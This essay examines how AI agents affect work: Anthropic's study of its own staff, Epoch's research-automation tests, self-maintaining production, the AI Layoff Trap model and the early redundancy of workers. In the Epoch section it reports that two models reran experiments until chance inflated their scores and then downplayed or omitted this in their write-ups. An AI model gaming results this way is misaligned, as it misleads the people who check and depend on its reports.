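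By August 2026, the AI agents that employees directed ran six hours for every hour the employees worked. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026) explains that the researchers counted only sessions an employee had started, added together the time of helper agents running within a session, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. These ratios measure running time and are weak evidence of how many people the agents replaced. For example, an engineer who runs twelve agents at once for half her week produces a ratio of six to one by herself.

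Output per person also rose, by much more in some jobs than in others. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries, legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires.

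Anthropic's revenue rose rapidly over the same months, which could explain some of this independently of agents. So Wilmers and colleagues tracked 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, month by month. They dated adoption from an engineer's first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters' output rose sharply afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code they had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

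This is a better test than the raw totals, but engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to start a large coding project has good reason to adopt then. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption wasn't random and that more code is not necessarily better code. Dominguez trusts the commit figure least.

#### Attention as the bottleneck

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only a fifth.

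The researchers also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so the engineers cannot be reading most of it.

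Employees increasingly manage AI agents instead of doing the work themselves. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of their interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents or monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%. Human time for this work is scarce, and some employees already use agents to do parts of it, such as sorting requests from other agents or reviewing their output.

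Hochstein, a software engineer, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company might sensibly let agents wait most of the time. The 80% figure is good evidence that people set the pace of these sessions, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would gain much by hiring more people.

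#### Fewer juniors, or a smaller share of them?

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In other departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of hires. In April 2026, around a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement and gave less weight to technical expertise in a particular field.

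All the percentages for juniors are shares of a fast-growing company. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's statement that Anthropic had tripled in size in a year. Technical hiring kept growing, but sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, so technical staff fell from 61% of the company to 56%.

If a company of 1,000 people grew to 3,000 with these proportions, its technical staff would rise from 610 to 1,680 and its junior technical staff from 128 to about 235. The number of juniors would nearly double, even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. At the old share, the company would have had about 350 juniors. The same reasoning applies to new hires, since 27% of 100 hires and 9% of 300 hires are both 27 people. Anthropic therefore hired fewer juniors than before only if its total technical hiring less than tripled.

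The company reports that it identifies jobs at risk and moves the people in them to other roles. One product design team handed AI its work writing short website texts, including the greetings on Claude's home page, and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in a given month of 2025. Reassignment is easier when the company is tripling in size. Wilmers and colleagues also acknowledge that protecting current staff does not help people the company never hires.

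#### A company studying itself

Anthropic was measuring the effects of a product it sells. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers told the Guardian that they doubted the study's motives and framing. At the time, the newspaper expected Anthropic to list on the stock market within weeks, and a company that earns a lot of revenue with few employees appeals to investors. Park adds that outsiders cannot reproduce the results because Anthropic released no raw data.

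The workplace is also unusual. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, which would increase agent hours whether or not the extra hours were useful. The estimate of meta-work comes from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. These limitations give little reason to doubt that junior technical hiring became less important at Anthropic, because that result comes from employment records and managers report the same change. It is harder to establish that AI caused all of the change, since a company also needs different people as it grows.

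### What Epoch's tests add

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of how models would do on one piece of AI research without humans. Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch then compared the results with the gains from SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

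OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no improvement.

Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The Epoch researchers had to check every result themselves, so handing over the experiments created more checking work for people.

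The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models evidently had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was a single problem, and success meant matching a good new paper on a fixed budget. That is a high standard, which many human researchers would also fail to meet, yet their employers keep them on. The result is strong evidence that AI developers still needed people for some of their research in autumn 2026, but a poor guide to how many they needed.

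Epoch's tests on its own staff's work cover more ordinary tasks. In the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues found them better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's house style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer produced a clean one. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may be meeting the easy requirements first.

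In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which makes it harder to replace the human reviewer with a second AI.

AI is getting better at this work. When an Epoch researcher tested AI on tasks from his own job in February 2026, it failed all of them, but by October Epoch was partly automating one kind of chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

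### How fast organisations can change

Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and predicts that it will spread in a similar way. Somebody discovers a principle, others turn it into products, and then firms and institutions gradually learn to use them. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

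Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) offers some support for this. The company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which takes time. All the businesses were Anthropic's customers, so the sample leaves out slower adopters.

I find the argument persuasive about hospitals, banks and ministries.

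Narayanan's argument is weaker for AI developers, which adopt their own systems first, and for new firms, which can organise themselves around agents from the start. If these firms can undercut older ones, competition will force the older firms to reorganise or drive them out of business. Narayanan also makes an exception for a break with past patterns, such as AI that improves itself without human help. His argument concerns the speed of the change, so organisations could still stop needing their staff, even if it took thirty years.

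### Machines that maintain themselves

Even an AI that did all its own research would depend on people as long as they built its chips and repaired its power lines. Self-maintaining production is a system of machines that can repair, supply and reproduce itself without human work. This is a physical condition, and whether the machines' owners could pay for it all without other people's savings is a separate question.

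The system needs energy, so machines must build power plants, obtain fuel or solar panels, and restore the grid after a storm. It also needs chips, which are probably the hardest part. Chip factories already move wafers with little human help, but they rely on very pure chemicals, specialised tools and the engineers who service those tools. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML assembles from many suppliers' parts, and the system would have to reproduce what those suppliers do too. It also needs robots, which require motors, bearings, batteries and sensors. All of these need metals and minerals. Some mines already use driverless trucks, but people maintain them.

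Repair is part of everything on the list, and it is difficult to automate because things break in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra still failed more than half of its trials in the XDOF robot tests, and a repair requires many such actions in a row. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step repair without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

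Whether such a system keeps going depends on how much work it takes to replace a robot. Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year for five years, or 40,000 hours in total. If building its replacement takes 10,000 robot-hours, including its share of the mining, power and chip-making, the number of robots grows by about 60% in the first year. If it takes 50,000 hours, robots wear out faster than they can build replacements, and people have to supply the missing labor.

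Even a small amount of required human work can limit the whole system's output. If each new robot needs 100 hours of human work and a million people supply 2,000 hours each per year, they can complete 20 million robots a year. Cutting the requirement to ten hours raises that to 200 million. The limit disappears only when no human work is needed, as with the engineering design.

Estimates of when that might happen vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every task instead, the date was 2047. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no firm view. The survey also predates the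 AI agents that now do much of Anthropic's coding.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar ask how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. They estimate that such a system could reproduce itself about once a year with current physical technology. They also describe a later and much more speculative stage, in which tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

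Even if the number of robots doubled every year, people would still be necessary for some time. Growing from a million capable robots to a billion would take ten years, and growing from ten million would take just under seven. Developing a robot that can do the work at all would take additional time. The slowest part of the system also limits growth. A new chip factory now takes several years to build, and the number of robots cannot keep doubling every year if the supply of chips for them doubles only every three years.

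In the stage when AI directs human workers, demand for human manual labor could be higher than it is today. Someone who had lost an office job might spend several years installing cables in factories, following an AI system's instructions. Those factories would eventually build robots to do the same work. The worker's pay would depend on how many other former office workers wanted the job.

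## Whether developers need people as customers and savers

People whose work no employer wants can still spend and save money. If companies replaced all their workers, they would seem to be cutting off their own sales. Many people therefore expect AI developers either to stop short of full automation or to ensure that everyone has an income afterwards.

### The argument from lost customers

In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) asks business readers "who will be your consumers?" if nobody has a job. He points out that even Henry Ford understood that his assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) gives an academic version of this argument, in which wages fall to zero, demand collapses and firms make goods they cannot sell.

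The argument runs as follows:

1. Firms need buyers.
2. Buyers get their money from wages.
3. If all firms replace their workers, nobody earns wages, so nobody buys.
4. Therefore no firm can profit from replacing its workers.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if everything before it is true, because a policy that would ruin firms if they all adopted it can still be profitable for each one. Suppose a carmaker pays a worker $60,000 a year, and he buys one of its $30,000 cars every five years, which brings in an average of $6,000 a year. If a tenth of that is profit, the company gets back $600 a year. If a machine can do his job for $30,000 a year, the company saves $30,000 by replacing him and loses $600. Most of the spending he gives up would have gone to his landlord, his grocer and other businesses, and the carmaker doesn't bear their losses.

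### The AI Layoff Trap

Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, discusses a March 2026 paper by two economists, "The AI Layoff Trap", that turns this difference into a mathematical model. A number of identical firms sell in the same market, and each decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. The model uses four quantities:

- *s* is the labour cost a firm saves on each task it automates.
- *l* is the spending the whole market loses when a worker loses that task.
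- *N* is the number of firms, which share the lost spending equally.
- *k* is friction, meaning how fast the cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a firm automates more.

A firm that considers only its own profit automates a fraction (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would choose (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs $1 per task and AI costs 50 cents, so *s* is 0.5. A displaced worker makes up half the lost dollar from other work or benefits, and would have spent 80% of the missing 50 cents in this market, so *l* is 0.4. If *k* is 1, the cost of fitting AI into a task rises from almost nothing for the first task to 10 cents at the 10% mark and 46 cents at the 46% mark.

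Automating a task saves a firm 50 cents and causes 40 cents in lost sales, of which the firm bears only 4. Each firm therefore keeps automating until the next task would cost 46 cents to convert, which happens at 46% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count all 40 cents and stop at 10%.

If all ten firms automate 46% of their tasks, each earns about 6 cents less per task than if none had automated, whereas each would earn half a cent more if they all stopped at 10%. But a firm that stopped at 10% while its nine rivals went on to 46% would be about 12 cents worse off, because it would suffer from their layoffs without the full savings from its own. Automating 46% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so they may all go that far even if they foresee the loss.

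Ganz compares this to Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the conditions they depend on, and to Keynes's observation that wages are a cost to one business and income for other businesses' customers. He imagines a kind employer who lays off some workers to avoid going out of business and laying off all of them.

More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales and stop automating at 10%, while a hundred firms would each automate almost 50%. Better AI also increases excess automation, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but these gains cancel out when all firms do it. The model predicts the most excess automation in industries with many small firms. An AI developer that sold to every industry would bear more of the lost demand than any of its customers, but as long as it had competitors, it would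 lose business by refusing to sell.

#### Which remedies work in the model

Most of the familiar remedies change the firms' decision only a little or not at all. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example above.

| Remedy | What each firm automates | What would be best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 10% |
| A universal basic income | 46% | 10% |
| A tax on profits | 46% | 10% |
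| Workers receive half of all profits | 44% | 10% |
| Displaced workers recover three quarters of their income instead of half | 48% | 30% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 30% inside the agreement, 46% outside | 10% |
| A tax of 36 cents on each automated task | 10% | 10% |

A basic income paid equally to people with and without jobs gives every firm more sales, but a firm still saves 50 cents and loses 4 cents when it automates a task. A benefit only for displaced workers would instead count as recovered income. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

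Sharing profits with workers helps slightly because they spend some of the money in the same market. But no firm would do it voluntarily, since each dollar shared would bring back only 8 cents in sales. Retraining and wage insurance close half the gap in the example, mainly by making more automation desirable. The gap would disappear if displaced workers recovered all their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

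Agreements between firms fail because each member gains by breaking its promise, and outsiders cannot easily see how much a firm has automated. The automation tax works because it lowers a firm's gain from automating one more task by 36 cents. That equals the sales the other nine firms lose, so each firm acts as if their losses were its own. A government would have to measure automation to collect the tax, and firms might move the work abroad.

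The model covers one market in one period and measures effects in dollars, which leaves out the benefit people get when AI makes goods cheaper. The two economists do not argue that firms are already in the trap. If they were, the economists would expect profits to be falling during mass layoffs, and they acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. But the model undermines the reassuring argument that firms will keep workers because they need customers. Even if layoffs destroy the demand that firms depend on, that loss gives no individual firm a reason to keep its workers.

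### Who else can buy

Demand need not fall when workers lose wages, because somebody receives the money that firms save. In a version of the model without friction, owners' spending makes up for the workers' lost spending if owners spend at least *l*/*s* of the savings (80% in the example) in the same market.

Owners are unlikely to consume that much. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) divides households into two groups and calculates that an extra dollar of "capitalized AI rent" (roughly, AI profits as reflected in asset values) raises consumption by only about 1.6 cents. But owners can also invest, and a company that builds a data centre buys concrete, chips and cooling equipment. The paper cites American figures for the first quarter of 2026, when equipment investment rose by 17.2% and data-centre investment by more than 22% at an annual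 rate.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods and services, and workers buy $60 billion of them. If their wages disappear and the $60 billion goes to owners instead, the owners might spend $10 billion of it on themselves and $50 billion on new power plants and robots. Total spending is still $100 billion, but the economy produces more robots and fewer consumer goods. If the owners instead leave the $50 billion in the bank and nobody borrows it, total spending falls and firms cut production. Stiefenhofer's equations cover output and wages but not spending, so they give no reason to expect total spending to fall rather than shift to investment. One of his wage formulas also contradicts his conclusion, because it makes wages rise without limit as employment shrinks to zero.

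The lost-customers argument works better as a warning about the transition. A cereal factory can't switch to making transformers in a month, and a supermarket chain that depends on office workers could go bankrupt during an investment boom. If owners are also nervous about investing, the result could be a long recession. The abstract that Ganz quotes limits the model to "a transitioning economy". Once producers have adapted to the new buyers, the loss of the old customers no longer holds back sales.

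#### Machines as customers

Some of the new buyers might be firms run by AI. Rushkoff answers his own question this way when describing what he sees as the vision of AI's billionaires. AI agents would earn money by doing jobs for companies, then spend it on the energy, memory, network access and processing power they need to do more jobs. An AI agent that pays for electricity is as good a customer to the seller as a household is.

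cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that demand has no value of its own. Anyone with a stock of food could find plenty of demand by offering it to lions, but the lions would give little in exchange. Sellers want customers for what they get in return.

A mine run by AI could sell copper to a power company, which sells electricity to a data centre, which designs better drilling equipment for the mine. No household buys anything, yet each firm receives something it can use. The chain can continue as long as each firm values what it receives more than what it gives up.

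A fully automated economy could supply a small number of owners with houses, medical research and private armies, or governments with roads and weapons. Firms could also use their output to grow, by getting more land, energy and machines. cousin_it expects competition to push firms towards growth whether or not a few people are still in charge of them, because a firm that spends its income on something else falls behind. One commenter on the post suggests that robots will build yachts for billionaires, and another replies that the yachts could be for other robots.

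cousin_it calls a world of competing, expanding AI companies the most likely future but gives little evidence for how likely it is. Still, the lost-customers argument holds that an economy without ordinary consumers cannot work, and one coherent example is enough to refute that. Rushkoff's picture also leaves open who owns the agents. If people own them, the agents' purchases are really those people's investments, and the income eventually belongs to them.

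Paying people so that they can remain customers doesn't solve the owners' problem either. Suppose an AI developer pays $1,000 in tax, the government gives the money to a household, and the household spends it all on the developer's services, which cost $400 to provide. The developer gets its $1,000 back but is $400 poorer, because it has in effect given its services away. If its machines would otherwise have been idle, the cost might be close to zero, so public transfers are easier to justify to owners in a recession than in a boom.

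### When automation can pay for itself

Workers also supply some of the money for investment. Their pension contributions and bank deposits help pay for power stations and data centres, so automation that destroys wages could cut off part of its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman ask when automation stops needing workers' savings, a point they call automation breakaway.

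Their model has three streams of income. Workers earn wages, owners of ordinary capital such as buildings earn a return on it, and owners of "artificial labour" earn the income that AI systems and robots produce. Artificial labour does the work of an employee, but investors can own it and pay to have more of it. People save a fixed fraction of each kind of income. Meanwhile, the economy has to replace equipment that wears out, keep up the quality of its AI and automate further tasks at some minimum pace. Breakaway occurs when

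savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ the investment needed to continue automation

For example, suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year. Workers receive $50 billion and save 10% of it, or $5 billion. Owners receive the other $50 billion, $30 billion from capital and $20 billion from artificial labour, and save 40% of it, or $20 billion. If automation needs $24 billion of investment, the combined savings of $25 billion are enough, but the owners' savings alone are $4 billion short.

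Firms then automate more tasks, including some that machines do worse than people did, and output falls to $98 billion. Capital still receives 30% of income, or $29.4 billion. The rest is now split equally between artificial labour and workers, at $34.3 billion each. Owners save about $25.5 billion. Even if the necessary investment has risen to $25 billion, they can pay for it without the workers' savings. The economy is poorer but has still reached breakaway, because income has moved from people who save little of it to people who save a lot.

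It is less clear why investors would want automation that lowers output. Edhan and Hellman take the minimum pace of automation as given rather than deriving it from what is profitable, and they do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

Once reached, breakaway lasts only if each further step towards full automation brings in enough extra savings from owners to cover the extra investment it requires. In the simplest version of the model, keeping up the same pace costs ten times as much when 5% of tasks are left as when half are left, although the required pace may be slower by then.

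Owners could reach breakaway and still need human technicians. An economy whose production maintains itself might still need workers' savings to pay for more machines.

Breakaway can happen, and workers can lose their importance as savers, while wages are still rising. A larger stock of artificial labour always increases owners' savings, but its effect on total pay depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between AI and people as their relative prices change. If capital receives a third of income, total pay rises when this elasticity is below three and falls when it is above three.

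#### Leaving workers' savings early

Edhan and Hellman also ask how long an investor should keep using workers' savings when it has a choice. They assume outside money brings extra burdens, such as bankers' fees, negotiations and some loss of control. They also assume replacing this source of money costs more if the investor does it quickly.

Suppose workers' savings provide an AI developer with $5 million this year and using them adds $2 million in costs, leaving the developer $3 million better off. If it expects wages to fall so far that workers' savings will provide only $1 million in ten years, with costs still at $2 million, it will eventually want to stop using them. Since stopping suddenly is expensive, it may start cutting back now, while the savings are still worth using.

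This result depends on outside money costing a developer more than using its own profits. If borrowing from workers cost no more, the developer would have no such reason to leave early. But where outside money does cost more, workers could lose their importance to investors before any single year's figures showed that investors had stopped benefiting from them.

Breakaway concerns where income comes from, not who receives it. If a former clerk owns shares, her dividends count as capital income in the model, and anything she saves from them helps the economy reach breakaway. She may still be one of the investors, even though investment no longer requires savings from her wages.

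### When lower wages starve investment

In some older models, displacing workers leaves the economy short of investment. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. When young, they do unskilled work and save half their wages, which they invest in machines and in their own skills. When old, they live on the income from both and save nothing. Machines replace young workers but make skilled older ones more productive.

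In one example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

Output almost triples at first, and the older generation, which owns the machines and has the skills, collects the gains. Young workers earn about half as much as before, so they save half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and skills, so output drops back and wages fall further. In the long run output is still 25% higher than before the improvement, but every later generation is worse off. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that a government could prevent this by taking some of the older generation's machines and sharing the income from them with the young.

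*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* finds that better robots can also reduce total output after a generation. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, similarly finds that displaced people may be unable to buy what smart machines produce, and that everyone can end up worse off. It warns that blunt remedies, such as weaker intellectual property rights, can make matters worse. *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), finds that harm to young and future workers is more likely when people save little, but that a large enough innovation can still leave people better off in the long run.

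The older generation in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model saves nothing, so its economy can never reach breakaway as Edhan and Hellman define it. If the owners invested enough of their windfall in new machines, the investment shortage would disappear, though the young might still be poor. Real companies can also buy machines out of their profits before paying shareholders. The assumption that owners consume everything fits retired people living on their savings much better than AI developers trying to expand.

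The two worries about displaced workers also require opposite behaviour from owners. Demand would collapse only if owners left much of their income unspent, while investment would dry up only if they spent nearly all of it on themselves. Consumption and investment could both be low for a while in a recession, if owners saved their money and were afraid to invest it. But if owners consume only 1.6 cents of each extra dollar, they have plenty left to invest, including in further automation.

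## How a worker's usefulness can end early

An AI developer that expects workers' savings to dwindle may stop relying on those savings while they are still worth having. Workers can also face early redundancy, which means that a person stops being worth employing before automation is complete, although the project still needs other people.

Early redundancy differs from mass unemployment under full automation, when no employer needs anyone. The company may still be hiring, and its total demand for human work may even be rising, but it has no reason to keep paying one particular person. Evidence that AI systems depend on people therefore gives an individual worker little assurance of keeping a job. The systems could need human work for another thirty years without needing any particular person for more than six months.

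### Work that lasts and work that repeats

Suppose an accounting clerk knows that one supplier always bills twice for damaged pallets, and knows which manager has to approve the refund. She can write this down in an afternoon, and an AI agent can then use her note in every branch for years without the company having to ask her again. Recorded examples, written procedures and designs are lasting contributions because they stay useful without the person who made them.

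Other work helps only with the case at hand. If a supplier goes bankrupt with half an order still in transit, somebody has to decide what to do, and last year's decision about a different supplier is only a partial guide. Similarly, after a technician replaces one pump, someone still has to replace the next one that fails. A company has to keep paying for this kind of work, but it pays only once for a contribution that lasts. A clerk whose value lies mostly in knowledge she could write down may therefore lose her job by explaining it well.

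Repeated work can turn into lasting work. Deciding how to deal with a bankrupt supplier takes judgement on a new case, but a thousand such decisions, stored with their results, can be used as training data. Similarly, people who rate an AI model's answers judge each one afresh, but a developer can use their accumulated ratings to train a second model to do the rating. Fresh human judgement is needed only while new cases keep differing from the recorded ones in ways that matter. Records also go out of date. If a supplier changes its billing software, the clerk's note becomes wrong and someone has to write a new one.

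### A model of AI that learns from its users

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model a labour market in which AI learns from workers and what it has learned decays. People teach the AI simply by using it in their jobs. Its capability grows at the rate

μ*H* − δ

*H* is the fraction of people who have jobs, μ is how fast the AI would learn if everyone worked, and δ is how fast its capability decays as errors appear.

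More capable AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives their employers more frequent chances to replace them. Each time, the firm renegotiates the worker's wage. If keeping her is worth more to her and the firm combined than replacing her is worth to the firm, they agree on lower pay and she stays. Otherwise, the firm replaces her with AI. The threat of replacement can therefore move money from workers to firms even when nobody is dismissed.

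Where replacing workers is profitable, employment settles at δ/μ, the share of people whose work is just enough to offset the AI's decay. Suppose the AI would learn 12% a year (μ) with everyone at work and loses 9% a year (δ) to errors. With 75% of people employed, it gains 9% and loses 9%, so its capability stays level. If more people worked, the AI would improve and displace some of them; if fewer did, it would deteriorate and employment would recover. Wang and Wong compare this to predators and prey, and employment can rise and fall several times before it settles. If the AI learned twice as fast, employment would settle at 37.5%.

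In Wang and Wong's model, fitted to American data, employment falls by 23% in the long run, with about half of the loss in the first five years, while productivity rises by 366%. The model also allows two other outcomes. In one, AI decays faster than its users can improve it, so it never makes sustained progress. In the other, replacing workers is never profitable, and AI improves without limit while people keep their jobs but receive a smaller share of income. If replacing a worker is moderately expensive, the same economy could end up with either lasting job losses or AI that improves without limit, so Wang and Wong call the consequences highly unpredictable.

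The 23% depends heavily on the assumption that AI capability has a half-life of 18 months. Under the formula, if the half-life were three years and nothing else changed, employment would settle at half that level, because the economy needs fewer people to renew contributions that last longer.

Wang and Wong also assume that AI learns as much from the thousandth accountant as from the first, which seems to overstate what the thousandth adds. Their formula gives the number of people who work, but not which people. Displaced workers in the model find new jobs while others lose theirs, so employment could hold steady at 75% even while individual workers keep becoming redundant early.

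When a firm replaces a worker, it also slows the AI's learning for every other firm. It ignores this effect, much as firms in the AI Layoff Trap ignore each other's lost sales. Wang and Wong calculate that the best subsidy for jobs exposed to AI would raise welfare by 26.6% at first and by more than 50% in the long run.

### What a worker can charge for her knowledge

Suppose an expert's knowledge is worth 100 to her company before she records it and nothing afterwards, because the company then has the record. She will lose her job once she records it, and she would earn 40 less elsewhere. Any payment between 40 and 100 would leave both sides better off.

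The company offers her 60, payable next year when the system works. If she agrees, the company will keep the record whether or not it pays her, and it gains nothing by paying. She can foresee this, so without a contract that a court would enforce, the promise is worth nothing to her and she should refuse. The company then loses a profitable deal, even if it meant to pay.

A contract for "a fair share of what the system earns" wouldn't help her much, since a court would have to work out how much of the system came from her work. She does better to ask for payment in advance, but then the company bears the risk that she takes the 60 and writes poor notes. They might settle on 40 at the start, which covers her loss, and 20 when the record passes an agreed test.

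Shares can also serve as payment in advance. They are worth more if her record is good, and the company can't simply take them back once she owns them. But if she receives them only after four more years in the job, they are another promise, and the company would save money by dismissing her in the third year. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's study of its own staff suggests technology employers should offer workers stock, and that it expresses doubt that AI adoption can be "pro-worker" without a financial stake. This is sensible advice for employees, but contractors, who do much of the recording, rarely get shares.

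A company that will need another expert next year has some reason to treat its current one well, but that reason weakens as the company runs out of experts to ask.

A worker's bargaining position is much weaker if 1,000 people know the same thing. Suppose one good record of their work lets the company automate all 1,000 jobs and gain 100 from each, or 100,000 altogether, while each worker loses 40. Together the workers could hold out for at least 40,000. Separately, each knows that refusing won't save her job if anyone else agrees, so even a fee of 5 is better than nothing, and the company may get its record for that amount. If the company wants examples from everyone, the workers could still deprive the model of all its training material by refusing together, but one refusal would make little difference, because a model trained on the work of 999 people is nearly as good as one trained on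 the work of 1,000.

Often there is no sale. If an AI system learns from people's ordinary use of it, as in Wang and Wong's model, the employer may already have the logs of that use.

Some employees seem to have realized this. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) recounts stories from Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. To replace an expert, a company often needs that expert to write the prompts, design the workflow and judge the output. One employee compared helping with this to building his own coffin. When two partners at a law firm asked a paralegal called Mark how he got such good letters out of AI, he declined to tell them. An executive complained that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

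Workers' secrecy makes sense because companies get most of the benefits. Of the AI uses whose benefits interviewees could identify, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% benefited employees directly. Open refusal is riskier than secrecy, since five of the companies got rid of staff who resisted AI.

### Annotators and hired professionals

Data annotators label, rank and correct the material that AI models learn from. Their job is to make lasting contributions, so they will probably become redundant before most people.

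In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the annotators who trained its chatbot Grok, about a third of the annotation team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* adds that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. The laid-off workers lost access to company systems immediately but were to be paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November at the latest. Most of those laid off were "generalist" tutors, and xAI said at the same time that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

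By March 2026 xAI was recruiting bankers, portfolio managers and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In early June it paused hiring for specialists too, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) noted that the company still had hundreds of specialists.

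The generalists closely fit the definition of early redundancy, since xAI stopped wanting them while it was looking for other people to do a related job. Whether their own work made them redundant is less clear. None of these reports shows that Grok had learned what they had to teach, and xAI may simply have changed its strategy.

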